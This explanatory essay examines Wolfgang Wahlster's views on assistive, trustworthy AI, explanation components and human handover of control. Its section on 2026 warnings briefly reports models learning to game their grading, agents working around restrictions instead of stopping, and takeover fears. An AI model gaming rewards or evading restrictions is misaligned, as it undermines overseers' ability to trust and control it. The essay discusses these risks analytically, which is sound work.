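# Wolfgang Wahlster on human-centred and trustworthy AI

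## Who is Wolfgang Wahlster, and what does he want AI to be for?

Wolfgang Wahlster, born in Saarbrücken in 1953, is a German computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1970s. He ran the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) for more than two decades, until 2019, and still advises its management. Two ideas recur in his public statements. The first is human-centred AI, which supports people's abilities and purposes while people keep control and responsibility. The second is trustworthy AI, meaning systems that can be shown to be reliable, safe, fair, transparent and open to human oversight.

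Much of his research concerned conversation between people and computers. In Saarland University's *Wolfgang Wahlster awarded the Konrad Zuse Medal* (2025), he dates his first published results on speech dialogue systems to 1975 and remarks that such systems are widely known today through ChatGPT. His 1981 doctoral thesis dealt with how a dialogue system could explain its inferences. A year later, aged 29, he took up Germany's first chair of artificial intelligence, at Saarland University, according to DFKI's *Professor Wolfgang Wahlster Honored with the Rudolf Diesel Medal 2025* (2025). According to his DFKI staff page, *Chief Executive Advisor (CEA)*, he directed Verbmobil from 1993 to 2000 and SmartKom from 1999 to 2003. Verbmobil translated spontaneous speech between German and English or Japanese, while SmartKom worked on dialogue systems that combine speech with other channels such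 as gesture. The President of Germany awarded him the German Future Prize in 2001 for his work on intelligent user interfaces. His staff page dates the start of his time as DFKI's chief executive to 1996, but Saarland University dates it to 1997.

Many people outside computer science know him for "Industrie 4.0", the German name for manufacturing in which networked machines, workpieces and software exchange data and AI helps steer production. DFKI credits him with coining the term in 2010. The term reached the public on 1 April 2011, just before the Hannover industrial fair, in an article for the Association of German Engineers. According to DFKI's *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021), he wrote the article with Henning Kagermann of the engineering academy acatech and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the federal research ministry. He also advised Angela Merkel's government on information technology from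 2006 to 2014 and sat on the federal Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and 2019. According to the profile *Wolfgang Wahlster* from hessian.AI, the Hessian research centre that made him a fellow, he heads the steering group for Germany's AI standardisation roadmap and sits on ten supervisory and advisory boards of companies.

### Who owns and funds DFKI

DFKI, founded in 1988, is a public-private partnership run as a non-profit company with industrial shareholders. According to its *Company Profile*, about 960 staff and 600 graduate students work there on more than 560 projects. An older issue of DFKI's newsletter lists Airbus, BMW, Bosch, Deutsche Telekom, Google, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SAP among the shareholders, along with the farm machinery makers CLAAS and John Deere. The supervisory board includes representatives of the federal government, four German states, several universities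 and a range of technology companies. DFKI announced that Oscar-Werner Reif, a corporate research head, took over as chair of the board in November 2025 from Ferri Abolhassan, chief executive of the IT company T-Systems.

DFKI has no institutional core funding, according to its *Mission Statement*. It depends on the projects it wins, and its direct commercial orders come mostly from its own shareholders. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), DFKI's entry in the German parliament's register of interest representatives, lists public grants for 2024 totalling about €73 million. These include €26.8 million from the research ministry, €13.6 million from the economics ministry and €9.8 million from the European Commission. Gifts came to about €0.6 million, mostly from Intel and Google for basic research. In the register, DFKI names Wahlster as one of seven people who represent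 its interests, though it reports that this work takes a tenth of one full-time post in total and that it does no lobbying on any particular law.

Describing AI as a helper in factories, cars and harvesters suits the ministries that fund DFKI and the manufacturers that own shares in it, which is a reason for some caution when Wahlster reassures the public. These ties also mean that he has spent decades getting research into working products, unlike many people who write about the purpose of AI.

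### Assisting people without copying them

Wahlster described the purpose of AI in a 2015 interview with Jan-Bernd Meyer of the IT weekly Computerwoche: "we want to assist people with AI where this makes sense". He wanted machines to add to human perception, movement, learning, planning and inference where a person can use the help. AI research, he said, does not try to reproduce human behaviour perfectly, with all its strengths and its many weaknesses, or to create a "digital homunculus", the artificial little man of the alchemists.

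Wahlster (2017) gave the argument at more length two years later in *Ansprache des Stiftungsprofessors 2017 beim Fundraising Dinner*, a speech on accepting an endowed professorship in Mainz. He compared AI with aircraft building. Aircraft builders did not simply copy birds, and AI researchers likewise draw on what scientists know about human intelligence without trying to simulate the brain exactly. He argued that an exact copy would not even be useful, because it would have the limits of the original. Birds cannot cope with extreme conditions, and human brains have only "bounded rationality", meaning that people decide with limited time, memory and information. Machines, he said, should overcome such limits and so complement the human intellect.

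The comparison with birds and aeroplanes is sound as a point about method, since nobody needs to rebuild the brain to build something that plays chess or translates. It gives much less support to the claim about purpose, because aeroplanes outfly birds rather than helping them to fly. An engineer who wanted to replace human judgement altogether could use the same comparison. On this account, AI is an assistant because the people who build and buy it decide that it should be. Wahlster does present it as a decision when he speaks of "our goal", and of AI researchers who work on assistance functions and not on a "super-homunculus".

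Wahlster said in Mainz that the goal was a machine intelligence that supports and complements human intelligence and also compensates for its known deficits. These are different roles. A phone that finds a nearby restaurant supports its owner in something they could do anyway. A program that finds regularities in very large amounts of data complements people, who are bad at this. Compensating for deficits is the hardest role to reconcile with being an assistant, because somebody must first decide that the human is the weak part, and the case for letting a machine act alone gets stronger where it is reliably better.

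Wahlster also said in Mainz that technology should adapt to the individual person, so that people no longer have to adapt to technology. This aim is close to his own research. A computer that understands spontaneous speech spares its user from learning commands, and user modelling, another of his fields, gives a system a continually updated record of what a particular user knows and wants. The same aims appear almost word for word in his short, undated exposé in *Künstliche Intelligenz für den Menschen* ("Artificial Intelligence for People").

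### The robot on the assembly line

His most concrete example of assistance, from the 2015 Computerwoche interview, is a lighter, collaborative robot that shares a workspace with a skilled worker in a car plant. Older industrial robots did heavy work such as spot welding and painting inside safety cages, away from people. The worker uses the collaborative robot for overhead work, and it hands him the right part or tool at the right moment. Sensors let it move aside when he comes close. The robot also needs AI methods that recognise what the worker intends, because he should set the pace rather than take orders from it.

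If workers are to set the pace, the robot has to recognise their intentions. A robot that ran a fixed programme and held out the next part every forty seconds would set the rhythm itself, as assembly lines have long done. When the worker may speed up, pause or change the order of the steps, the robot has to infer from the worker's behaviour which step comes next, and when. If it gets this wrong, the worker ends up with the wrong tool. Even a robot that never got it wrong would only make it possible for workers to set the pace. Whether they do also depends on the output that management expects from a shift, which Wahlster did not discuss.

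He overstated the safety of these robots when he said they "can in no case injure" people. In his previous answer, he had warned that large AI software systems almost always contain programming errors, so nobody should ever rely on them completely. The two statements are hard to reconcile, at least where a robot's safety depends on software.

DFKI's own research at the time adds a further complication. In HySociaTea, a project funded by the research ministry, its researchers studied "hybrid teams" of employees and several kinds of robot. They asked how software could help coordinate such a team, and how the team could give each subtask to the member best suited to it. If the software makes that choice, a person may receive instructions from the same system that directs the robots. This may be a good way to organise work, but it is quite different from a worker using a robot as an assistant.

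### Assistance and the forecast about jobs

Before he discussed assistance in the Mainz speech, Wahlster made a forecast that seems to conflict with it. He said AI would make it possible to automate jobs in transport, from taxi and train drivers to co-pilots. For graduates, he spoke instead of AI increasingly taking over "some tasks", and he named radiologists, lawyers, insurance and bank staff, and software developers.

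He expected the point about programmers to surprise his audience, and explained that, given enough training data, a learning system can itself produce the software for analysing medical images, in the form of a neural network, so that no programmer writes the rules. He was not describing a system that writes program code on request, as language models now do. Wahlster was blunter in the exposé than in the speech, dropping the word "some" and the remark that AI would take over only parts of programming.

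In the professions, a tool can assist people and also take over some of their work, because a job consists of many tasks. Software can help a radiologist by doing the first reading of routine scans, while she keeps the difficult cases, the conversations with other doctors and the responsibility. Wahlster's account does not settle whether the hospital would then need fewer radiologists, because each gets through more scans, or would order more scans instead.

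The distinction between tasks and jobs does not help with drivers, because Wahlster expected their jobs to disappear. A driverless taxi assists the passenger, and perhaps the company that owns it, but does nothing for the driver it replaces. Wahlster said in Mainz that the human being stands at the centre of his field's work, but he did not say which people he meant, and the people affected by one machine can have opposed interests.

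In *Der überflüssige Mensch?* ("The Superfluous Human?"), a set of slides on work in the age of AI, Köszegi distinguishes two visions of AI. In the first, which she traces to Alan Turing, algorithms replace inefficient, error-prone people in decisions and tasks. In the second, which she traces to J.C.R. Licklider, an early advocate of partnership between people and computers, machines take on what people find difficult, help them make better decisions and free them from routine. Wahlster's stated purpose fits Licklider's vision, but his forecast about drivers is much closer to the first.

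Employers also influence which vision comes true. In *KI nimmt Arbeit nicht ab, sondern gestaltet diese um* ("AI does not take work away but reshapes it"), an interview from Austria's public employment service (AMS), Stefan Strauß said that no data showed Austrian employees losing their jobs because of AI. That gives Wahlster some support, though only from one country. But Strauß also pointed to OECD studies in which saving on staff costs is a central reason for employers to introduce AI, along with hopes of higher productivity. A firm can buy a tool designed as an assistant and use it to employ fewer people.

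### DFKI's wording and his later statements

DFKI's official language only partly overlaps with Wahlster's. Its mission statement commits it to "human-centric AI", reliable and trustworthy AI, and a leading role for Germany and Europe. The statement lists global warming, social injustice and dangerous diseases as problems that AI can help with, but does not mention assisting or complementing people, or who keeps control. The corresponding phrase in the German text of the Lobbyregister entry is "KI für den Menschen" (AI for people), which is also the title of Wahlster's exposé. That phrase could also describe a system that puts drivers out of work and makes taxis cheaper for everyone else.

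DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* goes further than Wahlster did. It describes HumanE-AI.net, a European initiative, as an attempt to design AI as "supportive, non-replacement technology" that works like a "cognitive exoskeleton", supporting people in complex situations without deciding on its own. In his Mainz speech, Wahlster never promised that AI would replace nobody, and such a promise would have been hard to reconcile with his forecast about taxi drivers.

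Wahlster still gave assistance a prominent place in his keynote on AI for mid-sized companies on 18 September 2024. His slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Wahlster, 2024), distinguish assistance with physical work, which collaborative robots provide, from assistance with mental work, which generative AI provides. Assistance with mental work is new compared with 2015, when his main example was the robot on the factory floor. Other slides show AI working "hand in hand" with a factory worker and helping with the harvest. He also compared countries, listing production, logistics and collaborative robotics among Germany's main areas of AI, and advertising and consumer business among those of the United States.

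In a heading in the same slides, Wahlster wrote that AI detects 50 percent more caries lesions than dentists do. He cited no study for this figure and gave no false-alarm rate, and it is unclear from the heading whether the software advises the dentist or makes the diagnosis. The slides do not repeat the bird, the homunculus, the worker's control of the pace or the forecast about jobs, so those remain statements from 2015 and 2017.

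On 9 October 2026 the German science news service idw (2026) announced a video in which Wahlster discusses when AI research in Germany began, where its strengths lie and what is now emerging. The video comes from the Learning Systems Platform, which the research ministry launched in 2017 and whose steering committee includes him, according to DFKI's *Learning Systems Platform*. The announcement shows that at 73 he still speaks publicly for the field, but it gives only the questions and not his answers, so it adds nothing to what he said about assistance in 2024.

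## What does he mean by saying AI is better than natural stupidity?

In a 2015 interview with Computerwoche, Wahlster said that "artificial intelligence is better than natural stupidity" and immediately added that natural intelligence is better than artificial intelligence at very many tasks. The headline used only the first half of this slogan. Just before making the comparison, he had mentioned backgammon, where human world champions agreed that the best programs had become stronger than the best players.

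Wahlster closed his 2017 Mainz speech with the slogan. He said that when people asked whether AI was better than the human brain, the clear answer was "not yet by a long way", but AI was certainly better than natural stupidity. In 2015 he had compared people and machines task by task, so a machine could be better at backgammon and worse at raising children. This time he compared AI with the brain as a whole, and by saying "not yet" he allowed that the answer might change.

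The first half of the slogan claims little on its own, since even a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than a person who cannot add. Wahlster did not define "natural stupidity", but he probably meant the known human deficits that he wanted AI to compensate for. If so, the slogan is a short argument for complementarity, the idea that people and machines have different strengths and can do better together than alone.

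### An older joke

The pairing of artificial intelligence with natural stupidity is much older than Wahlster's use of it. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) meant the stupidity of his fellow AI researchers, whom he admitted to criticising "very harshly". The dblp record for *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 57* dates the article to April 1976, when Wahlster was 23.

In *The Undoing Project* (2016), Michael Lewis credits the psychologist Amos Tversky, who died in 1996, with a joke closer to Wahlster's meaning. Tversky said that his colleagues studied artificial intelligence, while he studied natural stupidity. He and Daniel Kahneman had shown in experiments that people misjudge probabilities in predictable ways, and a machine might well compensate for such errors. Wahlster's sentence ranks AI above stupidity, which neither McDermott's title nor Tversky's joke does.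 Wahlster may have been the first to put it that way, but there is no evidence that he coined it.

### Four kinds of intelligence

Wahlster based his "not yet by a long way" on a comparison of AI and people in four dimensions. Two days after the speech, he gave both marks for each dimension in *Künstliche Intelligenz versus menschliche Intelligenz* ("Artificial Intelligence versus Human Intelligence"), the first lecture of his Mainz series (Wahlster, 2017).

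| Dimension | AI | People | His example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor (perceiving and moving) | + | ++ | Football robots cannot match the ball skills of national players |
| Cognitive | ++ | + | Programs have beaten world champions at chess and Go |
| Emotional | − | ++ | Comforting a child is hard for a machine |
| Social | − | ++ | Football robots hardly ever pass the ball |

The robots belonged to a DFKI team that had won the robot football world championship five times. According to Wahlster, they tended to shoot for goal themselves, and his colleagues needed elaborate software to get them to play a one-two pass or an offside trap. He was more careful about cognitive intelligence in the speech than in the marks. In the speech, he said machines were superior only in some areas, where a system has to analyse extremely large amounts of data and many options quickly.

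He explained the pattern with the paradox that in AI research, hard problems are easy and easy problems are hard. Machines could find a fault in a computer chip or beat a chess master, which takes a human expert, but they could not manage everyday tasks such as changing a SIM card, understanding a joke or comforting a child. According to Wahlster, the expert abilities arose late in evolution and the everyday ones early. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same observation in the 1980s. Moravec argued that evolution has refined perception and movement for so long that people use them without knowing how, whereas they learn chess consciously and can state its rules for a programmer.

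Another of the lecture slides compares the brain with the fastest supercomputer of the day. According to the slide, the machine did about nine times as many calculations per second, weighed more than 100 tonnes and used over 8,000 times as much energy. The figures for the brain are doubtful. Nobody can measure its calculations per second directly, and the 9,000 kilojoules a day Wahlster gave for it is roughly what a whole adult body needs. The brain uses about a fifth of that, so its energy advantage is even larger than he suggested.

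His judgement about sensorimotor skills has held up best. In late 2026, no robot team could compete with professional footballers, and the organisers of RoboCup, the robot football championship, still aim to beat the human world champions by 2050. Driving is an exception, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

Wahlster was right about the direction of AI's cognitive intelligence but greatly underestimated how far it would advance. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Fast analysis of many options is a fair description of how a machine plays chess but a poor one of how a language model drafts a contract. Wahlster had also told Computerwoche in 2015 that AI did not reach even preschool level in everyday human intelligence, a claim that is plainly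 out of date for conversation and general knowledge.

Wahlster's minus for emotional intelligence no longer holds as he gave it. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of this ability. The models chose the right answer 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 56 percent for people. In such tests, the test-taker reads a short story and chooses what a person in it probably feels, or what would help. High scores don't show that a model can comfort a crying child, who may need someone to hold her, but Wahlster's objection in 2017 was that machines had only simple models for recognising emotions.

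Wahlster's example for social intelligence, a football robot that does not pass the ball, is a little odd because the robot's problem is with coordination rather than with people. Large teams of AI agents now divide up work and hand it on to one another, at least in software. Neither this nor robot football can show whether a machine can be a good colleague to a person.

Wahlster also said in 2015 that AI systems had hardly any chance on problems dominated by uncertainty, vagueness and a lack of experience. A DFKI colleague, Daniel Sonntag, still holds a similar view. In an interview at the 2026 IJCAI conference in Bremen for Müller's *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, Sonntag said that the open problems in his fields of application, such as medicine, had been the same for twenty years: uncertain, vague or incomplete information, and limited computing resources.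 He expects language models to keep getting better at reasoning, but does not see how to solve common-sense reasoning under uncertainty without involving experts and users.

### Do people and machines do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, as one would expect if they have different strengths. In this meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects, teams did worse on average than whichever of the two had done better alone for each effect, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations.

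AI helped people, which is what Wahlster means by assistance. But the help usually fell short of complementarity in the strict sense, because on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone.

Teams did worse than the stronger partner alone when they had to make decisions, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand. They did somewhat better than the stronger partner when they had to create something, such as a text or a picture, but only about a tenth of the effects came from such tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero.

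Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the team did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the team did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

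A person working with an AI has to decide in each case whether to trust it. Somebody who knows birds can often see when the program has misidentified one, but people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones will overrule the program when it is right. This is a problem for the slogan, because AI should make up for people's weaknesses at the tasks they do badly, and those are the tasks where the person tended to make the team's results worse. It also means that the case for teams, measured by results alone, weakens as AI overtakes people at more tasks. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most used older systems that gave predictions and could not hold a conversation.

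In a newer experiment with chatbots, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The language models, working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group who used whatever method they normally would. Some participants left out important details, and others missed the right suggestion among several. The models were already old when the results appeared, but a better model does not by itself make up for details the user leaves out.

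The best recent support for Wahlster comes from German breast cancer screening. Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, against 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back for further tests. The software marked scans that looked normal, and alerted radiologists when they had passed a scan it rated as highly suspicious. The AI so compensated for a human weakness, lapses of attention over thousands of mostly healthy scans, but the radiologists looked again and made the final decision. They also chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, and the researchers did not test the AI alone.

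### "Science fiction"

The limits of machines also led Wahlster to tell Computerwoche in 2015 that it was science fiction to claim AI could take on a life of its own and threaten humanity. After more than thirty years in the field, he said, he had more and more respect for human intelligence. He argued that machine learning differs in principle from human learning, that AI research aims to assist people, not copy them, and that machines had acquired very little common sense. He did not see the software behind route planning, Siri or shopping recommendations building up to a superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence that surpasses humans in practically every field.

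The last observation was correct, but the others do not establish his conclusion. A machine can learn differently from a person and still become very capable, as his own example of backgammon shows. Researchers' aims do not establish it either, because the question is whether a system might do something its makers did not intend. Common sense is a better argument, since a machine without it would struggle to take over, but this applies to the machines of the time.

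His main target was Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicts a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and transforms human life. When the interviewer remarked that Kurzweil had a large audience, Wahlster answered "Yes, unfortunately". He said that well-known American computer scientists had clearly distanced themselves from Kurzweil's ideas, though he named none of them. In Mainz, Wahlster went further and dismissed "singularity prophets" and other disciples of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. He accused them of using a vision from trivial science fiction novels to stoke fear of superintelligent robots.

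This came from a worry about hype. Wahlster said in 2015 that people without scientific standing in AI had repeatedly raised exaggerated expectations with popular books, first about neural networks and later about expert systems, and that a "bubble" was now forming around machine learning. When these expectations collapsed, American funders had drastically cut their research budgets. He credited German researchers' sobriety with sparing the country these "AI winters". His warning of a bubble was a poor forecast about the technology, and two years later in Mainz he himself called deep learning, machine learning with many-layered neural networks, a breakthrough.

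### The dangers he does accept

Wahlster considered Kurzweil's claims false, but he told Computerwoche that people's fears should be taken very seriously and that researchers should openly discuss the risks of self-learning systems. He wanted researchers to urgently improve the reliability of AI that controls or decides anything critical. He considered cyberattacks on AI systems especially dangerous because the software is so complex that people may not immediately notice when it behaves abnormally. He also listed programming errors, which researchers can rule out with automated logic only in small, safety-critical modules.

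Criminal misuse came last on his list in 2015, with terrorism and the financial underworld as examples. By the time of the Mainz speech, he considered it the main danger and had added totalitarian states. He also expected AI to help against manipulation. DFKI had just presented a system that detected old photographs presented as evidence for false stories. It searched the internet for earlier uses of the picture. This method cannot find an original for an image newly created by a generative model. A second method, which looked for traces of retouching, is closer to what investigators now need.

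This list is closer to the scenarios he rejected than he supposed. A system can do great harm without any wish to rule over people if it controls something important, contains errors nobody has found and behaves abnormally without anyone noticing. If such a system also had much greater abilities and more freedom to act, the reliability problem of 2015 would become a good part of what researchers now mean by loss of control.

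### The warnings of 2026

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that developers reward models for high scores instead of real help, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said at the same event in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it. Forbes Australia reported both warnings in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Also in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported cases of their AI agents working around restrictions instead of stopping.

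Wahlster's remark about popular writers without scientific standing does not apply to Hinton or Christiano. It was incomplete even in 2015, when Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was warning about machines that pursue the wrong objective.

A defender of Wahlster could accept the incidents and still deny that they point to a takeover. The agents were pursuing tasks people had set, using security gaps people had left open, and their operators could still shut them down. Better engineering and stricter security are the right response, much as Wahlster said in 2015. According to *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* ("The Fallacy of the Protective Counterforce"; Fersen, 2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 also concludes that current systems do not yet have the abilities needed for a comprehensive loss of control, though it records progress in relevant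 abilities. Eminent forecasters also make mistakes. Hospitals still need radiologists, although Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them because machines would do better within five years, or perhaps ten.

This is a strong reply to the claim that a takeover is three years away, but it gives less support to the term "science fiction". The safety report appeared in February 2026, before the year's most serious incidents, and its "not yet" implies that loss of control depends on time and precautions. Calling the problem one of engineering doesn't make it small as long as nobody has a tested way to control a system more capable than its overseers.

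Wahlster was right about the systems of 2015. Siri was not going to subdue anyone, and he repeatedly limited his statements with words such as "today's" and "so far". But his claim that AI could not take on a life of its own is about what is possible in principle, and the weaknesses he described in those systems cannot support it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his own "not yet by a long way" in 2017, which leaves open that a machine may one day be better than the brain.

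Other people at DFKI now put the matter differently. DFKI's *Die Herausforderung der KI liegt jenseits der Singularität* ("The Challenge of AI Lies Beyond the Singularity"), which lists the research director Andreas Dengel as its contact, argues that the future of AI depends less on how intelligent machines become than on whether people give them enough orientation, feedback and a place in society. Sonntag defends "weak AI", meaning systems with limited responsibilities whose results experts can check, which is close to Wahlster's assistant. But Sonntag told Müller that developers are deploying increasingly capable systems faster than anyone can build safeguards, and he wants regulation to provide more time before highly autonomous systems come into wide use.

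## Why should an AI system have to explain itself?

Wahlster worked on explanations decades before neural networks made them a public concern. His doctoral thesis, which Springer published in 1981 as *Natürlichsprachliche Argumentation in Dialogsystemen* ("Natural-Language Argumentation in Dialogue Systems"), dealt with the explanation component, the part of an AI system that explains the system's proposals in terms the user understands. He built one for HAM-RPM, a University of Hamburg program that conversed in everyday German about a street scene or the inside of a room.

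HAM-RPM often had to answer from rules that only usually hold and facts that are only probably true, which Wahlster called approximate inference. In *Glancing, Referring and Explaining in the Dialogue System HAM-RPM* (1978), Wahlster, Jameson and Hoeppner gave the example of a parking zone hidden from the program's view. When a user asked whether it had a tarred surface, the program could infer that it probably did, because a parking zone is in a sense part of a street, a street is a thoroughfare, and thoroughfares usually have tarred surfaces. Each assumption carried a degree of belief, such as 1 for the street being a thoroughfare and 0.7 for the parking zone being part of the street. The researchers thought such an uncertain conclusion was of limited use unless the program could also describe the reasoning behind it.

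While the program reasoned, it stored a trace of its inferences in a separate memory. When the user asked why, it searched this trace for the steps worth mentioning, put the most uncertain ones first and usually left out the trivial ones. It then turned the selected steps into sentences.

The user could keep asking why. In an example from Wahlster's *Towards a Computational Model for the Semantics of Why-Questions* (1980), the program infers that a Mercedes is cheap because it needs repairs, and that it needs repairs because its rear axle is bent. A user who then asks "How come?" may want to know either why the axle is bent or why a bent axle means the whole car needs repairs. To answer the second question, the program had to state the rule it had used. It could also give reasons unprompted when its confidence in an answer fell below a threshold.

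These explanations came from the stored trace, so they could omit steps but included only steps the program had taken. A neural network has no such list of rules because it stores what it has learned as a very large number of numerical weights.

### From liability to explanation

By 2015, when Computerwoche asked Wahlster about decisions in share trading, aircraft and self-driving cars, he had this kind of system in mind. His argument began with the law, under which a doctor is liable if the wrong treatment harms a patient. A doctor could never escape liability by pointing to a misprinted dose in a textbook, and Wahlster thought that blaming a computer's advice would be no defence either.

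The doctor can't check this advice by following the computation, because nobody can retrace in detail how a complex learning method worked through terabytes of training data. The advice may also be wrong for reasons that are hard to see. Wahlster mentioned overfitting, in which a system trained too much fits its examples so closely that it gets worse at new cases.

He therefore asked for less than full transparency. An explanation component should make the result "at least" plausible, in real time, and answer critical questions from the person ultimately responsible. If this person does not understand the explanation at all, they should not carry out the machine's proposal.

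Wahlster gave two examples. In the first, a system with learning mechanisms in the control room of a nuclear power station reports an incident and recommends an emergency shutdown. The operator must be able to ask why he should shut the plant down now. In the second, IBM's Watson, a system that answered questions from large collections of text, advises a doctor to perform a dangerous operation. Wahlster wanted Watson to explain itself as a colleague would, rather than just report that it had evaluated ten million data points.

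The interviewer objected that no doctor's knowledge could compete with millions of records. Wahlster, who had led what he called one of Watson's predecessor projects in Germany, replied that people must not misuse such systems as oracles. They should use them as an important source of information, keep a critical distance, and not permanently delegate all decisions to them. Likewise, a pilot must be able to switch off an autopilot that is clearly malfunctioning.

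Doctors soon had good reason to be wary of Watson. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported on the medical news site STAT that, according to internal IBM documents, Watson's cancer program had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments.

It is less clear that responsibility requires an explanation. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointed out that doctors responsibly prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, a doctor should ask for evidence of Watson's accuracy before asking for its reasons. Wahlster could answer that the doctor has to decide about a single patient, using trial results that describe a group. A good explanation may reveal that the program has overlooked that patient's pregnancy or misread a mark on a scan. This is a strong answer, but it only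 works if the explanation accurately reflects what the program relied on.

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

The control room is a poor example for Wahlster's rule. The power company loses electricity and money in an unnecessary shutdown, whereas a missed one can destroy the reactor. An operator who does not understand the recommendation should normally shut down the reactor before investigating. Engineers therefore build reactors with protection systems that insert the control rods automatically. German safety rules required the automatic systems to cope with an accident for the first 30 minutes without help from the operators.

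At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let water escape from the reactor, while a light on the panel made it appear closed. The emergency cooling pumps correctly started automatically, but the operators wrongly believed that the reactor held too much water. They cut back the flow, and part of the core melted. The machine's action made no sense to them, so Wahlster's rule would have supported their decision. But the accident also supports his demand for explanations, because a system that could have explained why the reactor needed water might have saved it.

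The rule works better for a planned operation than for an emergency, because the doctor can usually wait and ask again. If the patient is bleeding heavily, waiting could be fatal. The rule therefore needs an addition that Wahlster did not make in 2015. A person who does not understand the proposal should consider how much harm each option could do, both if the machine is right and if it is wrong, and choose the least harmful.

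Wahlster called the interviewer's example of high-frequency trading a very good one, but these programs trade within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to question each purchase. People can only set limits beforehand, stop a program when it exceeds them and examine its records later.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Grundlage autonomer Systeme* ("Artificial Intelligence as the Basis of Autonomous Systems"), Wahlster (2018) later allowed for this problem of time by having the system answer questions about a handover only if enough time remained. He also wanted a technical fallback that would put the system into a safe state if its central control failed, an emergency stop for the operator, and a complete record of inputs, outputs and internal processing steps to settle questions of liability after an accident.

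### Handing over control

Transfer of control is the handover of a task between an autonomous system and a person, in either direction. *The German AI Standardization Roadmap* (Wahlster, 2021), slides for a conference in Lübeck, presented a scheme for safe handovers with medical devices. After an incident, the device decides whether it needs a person and plans the handover to suit the situation, the task, the people and the available screens or loudspeakers. It then summarises the situation, presents the relevant part of its plan and explains why it needs help. The person can ask questions in a clarification dialogue before taking over, and returns control to the device afterwards.

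Wahlster's 2018 paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose route leads into an area for which it has no sufficiently detailed map. The car marks the area on the screen, announces that somebody must take over in three minutes, and explains why. In a factory, a worker who urgently needs a break can hand a job to a robot, though he may have to teach it the task. Wahlster warned that people would lose trust in a system that required their help at very short notice or for reasons they couldn't follow.

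Three minutes is far longer than drivers needed in Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). When asked to take back the wheel in non-emergency conditions, the 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. If a child runs into the road, there is no time for an explanation, and the car has to brake by itself.

DFKI researchers worked on the scheme in a project funded by the research ministry. DFKI's *TRACTAT* describes software that models how attentive the human helper is and how much they can take in. In DFKI's 2021 demonstration, a robot got help from a person who could have been on another continent. The software picked the most suitable cameras near the robot, or sent a camera drone if there were none. A follow-up project, DFKI's *CAMELOT*, aimed to have systems learn from past handovers so that fewer would be needed,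 which DFKI calls a core requirement of industry. Fewer handovers would mean fewer interruptions for people, but also less practice for the difficult cases that remain.

The slide after Wahlster's scheme shows an insulin pump that manages type 1 diabetes automatically. The pump is a hard test for the scheme because it may need help at three in the morning, when the patient is asleep. A patient whose blood sugar has fallen too low may also be too confused to follow even a clear explanation.

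Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues from Saarbrücken, Dresden and Freiburg have since worked out what a human supervisor needs. Saarland University's *Experts formulate "AI ground rules" for human supervision* presents their four criteria, published in 2024:

- Supervisors must have the power to intervene in the system and override its decisions.
- They must understand the system and know what their own intervention would do.
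- They must be in a fit state to do the job, and not drunk, overtired or bored.
- They must have the right intentions, which rules out villains and also staff who don't care.

Wahlster's 2015 argument covers power and understanding, and the models of attention in TRACTAT begin to deal with fitness. An explanation can help with understanding, but it doesn't help the recruiter in Sterz's example, who has already read 200 applications that day. It also can't give people the right intentions. A hospital manager who wants doctors to approve the machine's proposals as fast as possible can defeat the purpose of even the best explanation component.

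An off switch is also of little use to people who don't understand what the system is doing. In October 2018, automatic software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. One crew used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The next day, another crew on the same aircraft did not use them, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing had not explained the software in the pilots' manual.

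### Plausible or true?

The main weakness of Wahlster's argument is the word "plausible". An explanation can sound sensible to a doctor and still have little to do with how the system reached its result.

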